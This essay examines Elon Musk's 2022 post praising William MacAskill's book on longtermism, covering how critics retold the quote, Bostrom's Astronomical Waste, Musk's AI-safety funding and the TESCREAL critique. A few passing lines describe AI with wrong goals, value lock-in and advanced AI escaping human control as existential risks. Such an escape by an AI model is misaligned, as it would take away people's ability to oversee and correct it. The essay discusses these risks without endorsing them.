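# Elon Musk's post calling What We Owe the Future "a close match for my philosophy"

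## What did Musk post, and what was he endorsing?

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. On 2 August 2022, two weeks before the book came out in the United States, Elon Musk (2022) recommended it on Twitter: "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and was then the richest person in the world.

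That is the whole post. Critics of longtermism have quoted the second sentence ever since as evidence that the philosophy guides the very rich, and Musk's companies in particular. Some have also changed what "this" refers to, so the exact words, and what appeared next to them on screen, matter more than in most book recommendations.

### The post and the announcement it quoted

Musk attached his comment to a post that MacAskill had written on 29 April, more than three months earlier. In it, MacAskill (2022) announced that readers could pre-order the book, defined longtermism in a line and pointed to a thread in which he laid out the case. A copy on Upcarta, a site that collects recommendations, shows the two posts together. The Pakistani newspaper Daily Times embedded Musk's post in a report soon afterwards, with the same wording and date, but its text has only a shortened link where MacAskill's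 announcement would appear. Both sources therefore confirm Musk's wording, but only the Upcarta copy shows which post he was quoting.

Some accounts date the post to 1 August, probably because of time zones. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says This Upcoming Book Is 'Close Match' For His Philosophy* (2022), time-stamped 5:53am on Tuesday 2 August, places the post in "the early hours of Tuesday". When it is 1am on Tuesday in New York, it is still Monday evening in California.

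### MacAskill and effective altruism

MacAskill was an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford when the book appeared. He had co-founded three nonprofits: Giving What We Can, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The podcaster Ferriss (2022), in *Will MacAskill of Effective Altruism Fame*, credits them with moving more than $200 million to effective charities. MacAskill has since joined Forethought, and told 80,000 Hours in a recent interview that he works there on questions such as what character AI models should have.

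All three nonprofits belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acts on the answers. In Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022), MacAskill traced its beginnings to graduate school, when he wanted to know how his time and money could do the most about the world's problems. Its central idea came from the philosopher Peter Singer, who had argued decades earlier that anyone would ruin an expensive suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond, and that a child dying in a distant country has the same claim on us. Effective altruists added that we should compare ways of helping. Deccan Herald's *The techno-futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's mania* offers the example of insecticide-treated bed nets, which save far more lives in regions with malaria than donations to a local food bank do.

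Longtermism developed within effective altruism and extends that movement's impartiality about where people live to when they live. The two are still separate commitments. Many effective altruists work on present poverty or farmed animals, and a person can care intensely about the far future without ever comparing charities.

### The book's argument

In his thread, MacAskill reduces the case for longtermism to three claims: future people count morally, there could be an enormous number of them, and people alive today can make their lives better.

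To support the first claim, MacAskill asks readers to imagine a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. A barefoot child will later cut herself on the shards. Most people think the hiker should pick them up, even if the child won't come along for a year, or for a thousand years. The review also repeats a sharper version from an online forum, in which the hiker returns after ten years, watches a child step on the glass, and asks her age. She is eight, so she had not been born when the bottle broke. If people who do not yet exist have no moral claims, the hiker can walk away with a clear conscience, which hardly anyone will accept. A sceptic can grant all this and still think that we owe more to people close to us in time, just as we owe more to our own families. MacAskill's argument still holds with some discounting of that kind because of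 the numbers in the second claim.

MacAskill writes in the thread that future people will outnumber the living by ten thousand to one if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species. About 8 billion people are alive now, so that ratio agrees with the 80 trillion future lives that Big Issue reports as his estimate. If the population stays steady for another 500 million years, the total comes to 50 quadrillion. Each figure depends on humanity surviving that long, which is part of what MacAskill wants his readers to work for, so none of them is a forecast.

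The third claim matters most and is the hardest to establish, because most of what people do leaves no trace after a few centuries. MacAskill answers that the present is unusual. He compares society to molten glass, which glassblowers can shape while it is hot and which may soon cool and set, or shatter. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, by the philosopher Schliesser (2022), quotes this passage before disputing the argument around it. To judge whether an action has a lasting effect, MacAskill multiplies three quantities. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it lasts, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how far it depended on the action. A change that would have happened anyway scores close to zero, however good it is.

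MacAskill's main historical case is the abolition of slavery. He argues that economics did not make it inevitable, since the price of sugar in Britain rose by about half and the government paid slave owners £20 million, 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten accepts that the campaigners ended slavery sooner but doubts that it would still be widespread today without them. If abolition would have come by 1950 anyway, the campaigners did immense good by giving the world several generations of freedom, but they did not shape the next thousand years.

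MacAskill derives two ways to improve the future from the three claims. One is to prevent permanent catastrophe, such as extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills nine billion of the world's ten billion people, and a slightly larger war that kills all ten billion. The larger war kills one billion more people than the smaller one, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was a greater loss than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the larger war also prevents the existence of everyone who would have lived later. MacAskill considers engineered pathogens and AI with the wrong goals the most serious threats. He also worries about long technological stagnation, because a civilisation stuck at its present level would have to live for centuries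 with weapons it cannot defend against.

The other route is to improve civilisation's course, so that people who will exist in any case live better lives. The danger here is what MacAskill calls value lock-in, in which a single set of values comes to dominate and then persists for an extremely long time. He thinks advanced AI could cause this. A dictator might use it to build a surveillance state that no one could overthrow, and the AI systems themselves might preserve whatever values their makers gave them.

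A reader can accept one route and reject the other. The case for survival relies on the idea that it is good to bring happy people into existence. Many philosophers deny this, holding that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating more happy people. MacAskill argues against that neutrality at length. Someone who still accepts it has less reason to rank extinction above every other disaster, but can still want to spare future generations a permanent tyranny.

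All of this falls short of strong longtermism. As MacAskill defines them, longtermism holds that the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time, while strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key moral priority. The announcement that Musk quoted contained the weaker definition. A government that accepts the weaker view will make pandemic preparation a priority alongside hospitals and foreign aid, whereas on the stronger view, effects on the far future should usually determine what its priorities are. MacAskill has resisted the harsher reading of his position, writing in an email quoted by Deccan Herald in 2025 that longtermism "isn't about ignoring present-day suffering in favor of speculative futures".

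### What "this" could mean

Musk's "this" could refer to the book, to MacAskill's announcement, or to the view that the announcement describes. The book is the most natural interpretation, because "this" comes right after "worth reading" and the announcement advertised a book. But "worth reading" could also apply to the announcement thread, which takes a couple of minutes to read and outlines the whole argument.

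On either reading, Musk was expressing sympathy with longtermism, because MacAskill had said in his post that the book makes the case for it. How much of the book Musk endorsed is a separate question. A person could accept the one-line definition of longtermism without accepting the book's theory of population ethics, its proposal to try out new social systems in charter cities (jurisdictions with their own laws), or its advice to leave easily mined coal in the ground so that the survivors of a collapse could industrialise again.

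It is not known whether Musk had read the book when he posted. Advance copies were in circulation, and the economist Tyler Cowen was already calling it "new and excellent" in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), recorded on 7 July. No public evidence shows whether Musk had a copy. Ever Not Quite's essay *Control Group* mistakenly dates the post to "shortly after the book's release", which could lead readers to assume that Musk had bought the book and finished it. The book did not go on sale until after the post, reaching American bookshops on 16 August and British ones on 1 September.

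In calling the book "a close match for my philosophy," Musk was comparing it to views he already held. He did not write that MacAskill had persuaded him, or that he would do anything differently as a result.

### How retellings changed the endorsement

Critics of longtermism have often quoted the post correctly. Marx (2022), in *Elon Musk's useful philosopher*, calls longtermism a dangerous ideology but reports that Musk promoted the book and called it a close match for his philosophy. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, an equally critical article in The New Republic, also identifies the book as what Musk praised.

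The most common alteration replaces the book with "longtermism". Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who once promoted longtermism and now campaigns against it, quoted the post in full in 2022 and presented it as being about the book. In 2023, in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres wrote that Musk "calls longtermism 'a close match for my philosophy'". The essay *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, on Rupert Read's website, makes the same substitution but identifies the source as a tweet promoting MacAskill's book.

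This is a fair paraphrase, given what the announcement said about the book, but it is loose as a quotation and can mislead when the writer means a different kind of longtermism. Torres's article is about a programme of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital beings living in simulations. Musk may well like parts of that programme, but the definition he quoted mentions none of it. Deccan Herald makes a smaller error by quoting Musk as calling the book a close match "to" his philosophy, which doesn't change the substance.

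A 2023 essay in The Conversation goes further and wrongly says Musk called "MacAskill's effective altruism" the close match. Neither Musk's post nor the announcement he quoted mentions effective altruism, and a few paragraphs earlier the essay correctly reports him saying only that MacAskill's philosophy echoes his own. The mistake also affects the essay's argument, which measures Musk against effective altruism's original aim of helping the global poor. It faults him because he apparently gave nothing to the World Food Programme after its director publicly asked him and Jeff Bezos for $6 billion in 2021. That may be a good reason to criticise Musk, but it doesn't show that he fell short of principles he had claimed to hold, because he had praised a book about the long-term future.

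The largest shift appears in People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (May 2023). The article names neither MacAskill nor his book. It introduces the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as the father of longtermism and describes a racist email he once wrote. It then lists Musk among the people who have "expressed support for Bostrom's ideas" and reports that Musk called "the philosophy" a close match to his own beliefs. It defines that philosophy as the belief that present lives and problems are "unimportant compared to the problem of protecting the future of humanity", which is harsher than anything in the announcement. A reader would think Musk had used these words about Bostrom and about a doctrine that dismisses the living. Musk did praise Bostrom in 2022, when he shared the paper "Astronomical Waste", but in a separate post and in different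 words.

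## How close were Musk's views and connections to longtermism in 2022?

Musk had known Bostrom's work for years before he shared "Astronomical Waste". By mid-2015 he had endorsed Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of machines smarter than people, and his money was about to help fund Bostrom's research. His published text messages with MacAskill begin in March 2022, four months before the post.

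### The gift to the Future of Life Institute

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. An FLI photograph shows Musk there with Bostrom and Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can with MacAskill. Musk then gave FLI $10 million for a global research programme to keep AI beneficial (Galef, 2015). He was an adviser to FLI and to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

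Some of the money was for a research centre on AI strategy under Bostrom's direction. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists a recommended grant of $1.5 million for it. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes this as the programme's largest grant, shared between the Cambridge centre and Bostrom's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the first round drew on $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose staff overlapped with the effective altruism community. Musk therefore supplied about five-sixths of the pool. If we divide the $1.5 million in the same proportion, his share was roughly $1.25 million, and Bostrom's institute received only part of that.

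Many of the other grants went to computer scientists, such as Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon, who worked on AI systems that explain their decisions, and Thomas Dietterich, who worked on systems that can cope with situations their designers never anticipated. Musk said at the time that he agreed with leading AI researchers that safety was important. People can think so without being longtermists, since an AI catastrophe could kill people alive now. The gift is good evidence that Musk worried about AI early and paid for research on it, but weaker evidence that he did so for the sake of distant generations.

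In August 2015 Musk also spoke at EA Global, an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco area, on a panel about AI risk with Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One journalist called the panel the "most hyped event" of the conference, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Bostrom gave a separate talk there on what is lost when technology is delayed, the subject of "Astronomical Waste". EA Global (2015) lists a recording of the talk in *Nick Bostrom*. Musk could have encountered the argument there, but nothing shows that he heard the talk.

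### MacAskill's texts about Twitter

On 29 March 2022 MacAskill texted Musk about Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation MacAskill was advising. The messages became public that September, during the lawsuit over Musk's attempt to back out of buying Twitter. *Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer* (Bove, 2022) reports that MacAskill proposed a joint bid and said Bankman-Fried had been interested in buying Twitter "and then making it better for the world".

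Musk replied, "Does he have huge amounts of money?" MacAskill put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion and relayed that he could easily contribute $1 billion to $3 billion, could feasibly contribute $3 billion to $8 billion, and might be able to contribute $8 billion to $15 billion with outside financing. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him. "Very much so!" MacAskill answered, adding that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well. Musk agreed to an introduction.

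Musk and Bankman-Fried never made a deal. In April, Musk's banker at Morgan Stanley suggested that Bankman-Fried might put in $5 billion, and Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried really had $3 billion in cash. Bove concluded from the texts that Musk had dropped him. Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022) reports instead that the two men spoke by phone and that Bankman-Fried then told Musk he was no longer interested. Bankman-Fried was not on the list of investors that Musk filed in May. Fortune (2022) reported that after FTX collapsed in November, Musk said he had never heard of Bankman-Fried until people began recommending him.

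MacAskill has since said that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a good investment, and that he himself had no strong view on the idea and only wanted Bankman-Fried and Musk to talk. Separately, MacAskill was in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half his wealth, which in 2022 meant more than $100 billion, and for a time seemed likely to start giving on a much larger scale. In a forum discussion, *Will MacAskill’s role in connecting SBF to Elon Musk*, some members of the movement saw the texts as an ordinary introduction between acquaintances, while others objected that MacAskill had quoted sums and vouched for Bankman-Fried in a highly controversial deal.

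The texts show that a leading longtermist was trying to build a relationship with Musk and expected him to see concern for the long-term future as a point in someone's favor. They show much less about Musk's own motives, because his questions were about money and trust.

### The argument of "Astronomical Waste"

Musk's 2022 repost of Bostrom's paper included the line "Likely the most important paper ever written". Deccan Herald's report doesn't make clear whether Musk wrote those words or passed on someone else's, but either way he was recommending the paper to his followers.

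*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space, where an advanced civilisation could support people with energy from stars that now goes unused. Bostrom assumes there are 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With technology that engineers have so far only outlined, a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could therefore run 10³⁸ minds at once, so if each lives for a century, every century of delay means losing 10³⁸ lives. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom adds an estimate with 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star, or 10²³ in all.

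Bostrom gets one of his conversions slightly wrong. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so his first estimate implies 3 × 10²⁸ lives lost per second. He rounds this to "about 10²⁹" and later writes "more than 10²⁹", which is roughly three times too high. His second estimate implies about 32 trillion lives per second, so his often-quoted figure of over ten trillion is correct. The error doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on the numbers being very large, and the guesses about future computers are far less certain than the division.

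Bostrom argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying settlement, even though bringing settlement forward by a single second would do more good than any charity. His reason is that a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves ten million years on average, so it would be worth delaying settlement by up to ten million years to achieve it. By the same arithmetic, getting there a year sooner does more harm than good if it adds more than about one in a billion to the risk of extinction. Bostrom concludes that, for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

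Bostrom makes an exception for utilitarians who care only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. Some people alive today might survive to enjoy the settled universe if medicine could halt ageing in time, and he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about one per cent. These utilitarians have to balance safety against speed, because people who die of old age before then gain nothing.

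According to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, longtermists mostly cite the paper for what would be lost if humanity never expanded. Deccan Herald quotes the figure of ten trillion lives lost with each second of delay but leaves out the conclusion about safety, so its readers could easily think Musk had praised an argument for speed. We can't tell from his one line of praise which half of the paper impressed him. But the paper gives little support for loosening safety rules so that rockets fly sooner, unless the rockets themselves reduce existential risk.

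Bostrom's paper also makes a stronger claim than MacAskill's book. Bostrom writes that standard utilitarians should devote all their efforts to ensuring that humanity eventually settles space, which is close to strong longtermism. If Musk meant the praise seriously, his repost is better evidence that he sympathized with strong longtermism than his post about the book.

### Mars and the Tesla pay email

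Musk believes that his rockets reduce existential risk. In 2017 he wrote to a Tesla lawyer about a pay package later valued at $55.8 billion, saying he wanted the extra money to go "toward minimizing existential risk by putting the money toward Mars". He added, "This is kinda crazy, but it is true." The email emerged in a lawsuit between Musk and Tesla shareholders, Deccan Herald reports. It predates the book by five years, and Musk was not writing for the public, but he was writing to a lawyer about his own pay, where a noble purpose was useful to him.

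He has said much the same in public. The EA Forum's entry on Musk quotes him as saying he intends to put about half his money toward problems on Earth and half toward a self-sustaining city on Mars, in case a meteor or a third world war destroys civilisation here. Both statements describe plans rather than actual spending.

Musk's interest in Mars is also older than Bostrom's paper, so the paper cannot have started his Mars project. He gave $5,000 to the Mars Society in 2001 and founded SpaceX in 2002, a year before "Astronomical Waste" appeared. Longtermist writing may have given him arguments and vocabulary for the project later.

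### Where Musk and the book agree and differ

Musk and MacAskill are closest on AI. In 2023 Musk said that AI far smarter than any human was "potentially the most pressing" existential risk, which is close to MacAskill's ranking. Musk has responded partly by building the technology himself. He co-founded OpenAI, and his company Neuralink aims to connect brains to AI so that people can keep pace with machines. In 2025 he wrote that the greatest existential danger was having the "woke mind virus" programmed into AI, a fear that resembles MacAskill's worry about value lock-in. But Musk was objecting to particular values he considers harmful, whereas MacAskill doesn't want anyone's present values locked in, including his own.

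Musk and MacAskill share the distant goal of settling space but disagree about its urgency. Musk told Fox News in 2025 that the expanding sun will incinerate the Earth in "several hundred million years", which is about the period covered by MacAskill's larger population estimate. MacAskill also thinks that civilisation could last far longer if it spread to other stars. Yet Musk describes settling Mars as a race to make the planet self-sufficient before war, a meteor or slow decline ends the chance. A Martian city would help with only some of the dangers that MacAskill ranks highest. Distance might protect it from an engineered pandemic, but a hostile superintelligence could presumably follow people there. Asteroids are the classic reason for settling a second planet, but MacAskill treats the search for dangerous ones as a success because astronomers have already found most of the largest.

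The longtermist case for a Mars city depends mainly on how much safety it would provide, and how soon. If it would sharply cut the chance of extinction this century, a longtermist should want it quickly. But if the city would need supplies from Earth for generations, the money would probably do more good spent on preventing pandemics. Even Robert Zubrin, the president of the Mars Society, calls Musk's colonisation plan "nuts", though he wants people to go to Mars for the challenge and the science.

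MacAskill shares some of Musk's concern about birth rates. In What We Owe the Future, he argues that falling fertility could cause long stagnation, because a shrinking population has fewer researchers and new ideas are getting harder to find. He also thinks that having children can be a way of doing good, but he rejects limiting contraception or abortion to raise the birth rate. MacAskill takes both falling fertility and global warming seriously, but Musk went further in 2022, posting that population collapse from low birth rates is "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming".

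Musk and MacAskill are furthest apart on present-day poverty, which MacAskill's weaker form of longtermism leaves room to fight. According to The Conversation, when the World Food Programme asked for $6 billion in 2021, Musk offered to pay if the United Nations could prove the sum would end world hunger. The agency's head replied that it would not, but that it would save about 42 million people from starvation, and supplied a plan. That is roughly $143 a person. An effective altruist would also have asked for evidence, but would then have compared the plan with other uses of the money. Musk instead gave a similar amount to his own foundation, with little public explanation. The gap widened in 2025, when he helped to cut American foreign aid.

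### How others judged the match

An essay in The Conversation calls Musk's record "choppy" and compares his companies with other ways of doing good. Musk has presented self-driving cars as a moral imperative because they could prevent road deaths. The essay argues that public transport, safety laws and more walkable cities could also save lives without enriching him. This is a fair objection to treating Tesla as philanthropy, but it leaves open whether Musk sincerely cares about the distant future.

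People who have worked with Musk tend to think he cares about the long-term future. Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, told Deccan Herald that Musk "makes money now and spends it on making the long-term future good". Musk helped to fund FLI, so Tegmark is not a neutral judge. Bostrom, whose institute also benefited from Musk's funding, was more reserved in 2025, when he gave his impression that Musk is "not a follower of any one particular school of thought" and prefers to reach his own conclusions. Musk was already committed to Mars when the main longtermist texts appeared, which supports Bostrom's view.

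People who share a concern for the far future can also disagree about Mars. The Conversation cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who warns that a headlong race into space could end in interplanetary totalitarianism, as armies and corporations divide up the solar system. That would be value lock-in on a larger scale than is possible on one planet. A longtermist who found Deudney convincing would want to slow down the settlement of Mars, which Musk regards as life insurance for the species.

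## How do critics use the quotation, and does their argument hold?

Sixteen days before Musk praised MacAskill's book, Torres had already argued in Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022) that Musk's decisions "make the most sense" if he follows Bostrom's version of longtermism. Torres cited Musk's repost of "Astronomical Waste" and several similarities between Musk and Bostrom. Both want to settle space, improve human intelligence with technology and prevent a catastrophe caused by superintelligent machines. Torres added that Musk, like Bostrom, seems to worry about less gifted people having too many children.

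The similarity on AI is real. Musk had often warned about superintelligent machines, and in 2014 he called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "worth reading", a phrase he later used for MacAskill's book. The similarity on space is looser, because Bostrom ranks safety far above speed, as Torres acknowledges. The claim about gifted people is the weakest. In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than more intelligent ones, among the existential risks, but he added that genetic engineering would soon let parents offset the trend. Torres's evidence about Musk is a post saying that richer people have fewer children.

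After 2 August, Torres added the new post to this case. Torres (2022), in *Understanding 'longtermism'*, quoted it in full as one of several places where readers might have come across the philosophy, and wrote that longtermists "have the ears of billionaires like Musk". Three weeks later, in *Selling "longtermism"* (2022), Torres described a first phase of the movement that included "wooing billionaires like Elon Musk", called it "wildly successful", and offered Musk's words as the proof.

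By May 2023, critics had connected the quotation to Neuralink. People of Color in Tech put it right before a sentence about the company's reported plan to "kickstart transhuman evolution", which leaves readers to conclude that the philosophy explains the implants. That conclusion depends on a larger theory about how longtermism and transhumanism are related.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics for the website Truthdig, according to the site's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* They published their full argument about why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the journal First Monday in April 2024. AGI usually means AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of intellectual work.

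The acronym stands for seven ideologies, in roughly the order they appeared. Transhumanists believe people should use technology to become smarter, healthier and longer-lived, and eventually posthuman. The Extropians, who organised in 1988, were a libertarian branch of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to overtake human beings and transform the world faster than anyone can follow. Cosmists hope our posthuman descendants will spread through the universe and re-engineer it. Rationalists are a community that formed around the website LessWrong to improve human reasoning, and many came to see AI as the most important problem. The last two are effective altruism and longtermism.

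Gebru and Torres trace all seven back to eugenics, the project of improving the human stock by influencing who has children. Their main link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They describe modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose enhancement instead of the state imposing it. They also cite messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, and a system for scoring people that the Centre for Effective Altruism once tested. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points under that system.

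Several of the movements also involve the same people. Bostrom was an active Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and helped to create longtermism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another former Extropian, founded both LessWrong and the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Torres writes in *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, that the movements share the hope that posthumans will settle the accessible universe and live in a technological utopia. In this view, AGI would make this possible, so humanity must build it as quickly as it can while keeping it under control.

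Musk appears in this history mostly as an investor and founder. In *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the First Monday paper, Globaia names him among the funders of DeepMind and the people who pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Globaia also notes that he founded the AI company xAI three months after signing FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The guide's data file lists Musk as a longtermist because he "calls longtermism 'a close match for my philosophy'". Globaia credits the affiliations it lists to a table and notes in the paper, so Gebru and Torres probably rely on the post too, although the wording may be Globaia's.

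Critics can easily read too much into shared people and money. Globaia's list of funding pairs a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant with xAI, then explains that the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI. Open Philanthropy's grant to that nonprofit did not fund Musk's company.

The argument about descent from eugenics has a similar weakness. Huxley's career shows where one strand of transhumanism came from, but MacAskill's main argument for caring about future people, the broken glass on the trail, has nothing to do with intelligence or heredity. The mailing list and the IQ score are better evidence, because they concern what people inside these movements believed and did. Torres also found a passage in MacAskill's book that fits the thesis. MacAskill writes that if the population shrinks, cloning scientists of Einstein's ability or engineering people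 to be better researchers could keep technology advancing. He presents this as a possibility, as he does with AI that carries out research, but the book does consider human enhancement.

Some researchers apply the thesis much more broadly. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes a dispute between people who study AI's present harms and people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. Some in the first group have claimed that all concerns about alignment are rooted in eugenics. But whether advanced AI will escape human control doesn't depend on what the first people to predict it believed about eugenics.

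### Does Musk hold the book's view?

Critics need four claims to draw a conclusion about longtermism from the post: Musk endorsed the book, he holds its view, that view drives his projects, and longtermism therefore shares responsibility for them. Musk clearly did endorse the book, whether or not he had read it, but the argument runs into difficulties starting with the second claim.

Torres argues that the book presents only a mild version of longtermism. In 2019 MacAskill wrote on the EA Forum that a stronger definition, on which long-run outcomes are what we should care about most, was "probably right", but he preferred the weaker one because it appealed to more people, including policymakers and business leaders. In a 2021 paper, he and the philosopher Hilary Greaves estimated that the Milky Way could hold 10⁴⁵ digital people, but the book leaves out such huge numbers. MacAskill said he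 ran out of space. Torres suspects he thought the numbers would sound too strange. *A Harmful Idea*, a reply to Avital Balwit's defence of longtermism, also cites MacAskill's remark that people who want to do the most good should focus on improving the very long-run future.

So critics have good grounds for thinking that MacAskill's own views go further than the definition in his announcement, but this isn't evidence that Musk's do. If MacAskill chose the milder version to win over business leaders who would reject the stronger one, then Musk's praise is what we would expect from a business leader who accepts only the milder version. Musk's repost of "Astronomical Waste" remains better evidence that he sympathizes with the stronger version.

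Musk had also described his philosophy a few months earlier, in a TED interview that Torres quotes. He said he wanted "to expand the scope and scale of consciousness", both biological and digital, so that we could better understand the universe. The mention of digital consciousness supports Torres's reading, since MacAskill's book has little on the subject. But MacAskill wants civilisation to last mainly so that future people have good lives, whereas Musk wants it to last so that more minds can ask better questions. A contented civilisation with no interest in science would meet MacAskill's standard but disappoint Musk. For most practical purposes the two aims support the same actions, which could be all that Musk meant by "a close match".

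Menhard, in *An odd and peculiar ideology*, goes well beyond this and calls longtermism the central school of thought of tech giants like Musk. The writer Ozy Brennan objects to this kind of inference in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan accepts that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology and that intelligent beings should spread to the stars. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths, yet they agree on these assumptions. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats anyone who holds one TESCREAL belief as holding them all. Plenty of effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without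 being transhumanists.

Gebru and Torres partly allow for this. Globaia notes that they don't claim everyone connected with these ideologies accepts every belief in the bundle, and that their subject is the set of ideas behind the AGI race. That is a fair answer for a theory about an industry, but it makes the acronym less useful for judging one man. If someone can belong to the bundle without sharing most of its beliefs, placing Musk in it doesn't tell us which beliefs he holds.

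### Do these ideas drive his companies?

SpaceX and Musk's interest in Mars both predate "Astronomical Waste". Effective altruism got its name only in 2011 and longtermism later that decade, so neither can have inspired the company under those names. Bostrom's paper on existential risks, however, came out in 2002, the year Musk founded SpaceX.

Torres could answer that the larger movement is older than its newest members. Extropians were calling for boundless expansion in the late 1980s, and Musk might have picked up their ideas before he founded SpaceX. Showing that he did would take evidence of what he was reading or whom he knew at the time, and his opinion of a book from 2022 isn't that evidence. Marx mentions Musk's plan alongside that of Jeff Bezos, who wants to see a trillion people living in floating space colonies, but doesn't suggest that either man got his plan from MacAskill.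 Most people who dream of living in space didn't get the idea from a population ethicist.

The case for influence is stronger on AI. Globaia reports that *Superintelligence* influenced Musk, and he helped found OpenAI the year after recommending the book. He had already invested in DeepMind, so the book cannot have started his interest in AI, but it may well have shaped his fears about it. Neither those fears nor his gift to FLI proves that he is a longtermist.

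The inference from the quotation to Neuralink takes several steps: Musk likes longtermism, longtermism belongs to the same bundle as transhumanism, so Musk is a transhumanist, and that is why he makes brain implants. Brennan's objection applies to the step from longtermism to Musk's transhumanism, because a person can accept longtermism and reject transhumanism. Torres argued more directly in the July 2022 Salon essay, quoting Musk's hope to "jump-start the next stage of human evolution". That remark suggests transhumanist sympathies, and Musk's praise for MacAskill's book adds very little evidence of them.

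Torres has since made a stronger claim, arguing in Jacobin (2025) that many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans, which Torres calls a preference for human extinction. Musk's stated reason for Neuralink is that implants would let people keep pace with AI. This may not work, and it may not be his real motive, but it is a plan for people to stay relevant.

Critics can also attribute too much to longtermism. Torres counted Musk's attempt to buy Twitter among the actions that his worldview had shaped. Bankman-Fried was interested in the same purchase, so a longtermist might see some use in owning Twitter, but it was not an obvious priority. According to The New Republic, MacAskill's book directs readers towards work on pandemic defence, cheap diagnostics and protective equipment, and towards nonprofits that promote clean energy. Large gifts to that kind of work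 would be the clearest sign that the book's view drove Musk's spending. His best-known gift to prevent an existential risk is the $10 million he gave FLI seven years before the book came out.

### Does longtermism share the responsibility?

Suppose longtermism did influence Musk. It would be partly responsible for his actions if it recommended them, or if it made people who accept it more willing to do harm. Torres fears that it does make people more willing to do harm. If the end is paradise and the end can justify the means, Torres asks, "what exactly is off the table"? Someone might share this worry because Bostrom once calculated that, given even a 1 per cent chance of an enormous future population, a tiny reduction in existential risk would be worth more than billions of human lives.

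Brennan replies that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on such results. Philosophers mostly treat them as paradoxes and try to find a way to avoid them, and effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument before it reaches a monstrous conclusion. Open Philanthropy divides its money between people alive now and people in the future. Other defenders of longtermism complain that Torres judges conclusions in academic papers as practical advice, when they follow only from certain assumptions.

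This reply is reassuring about the movement's main funders, who have colleagues, critics and published reasons for their grants. It is less reassuring about a billionaire who answers to almost no one, and Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled point at which to stop following the argument. So the reply doesn't resolve Torres's concern about unaccountable power. But to show that longtermism had made Musk worse, critics would need a case in which he used the distant future to excuse something harmful. The Tesla email, in which he linked his pay to Mars, comes closest, but he wrote it long before he endorsed the book.

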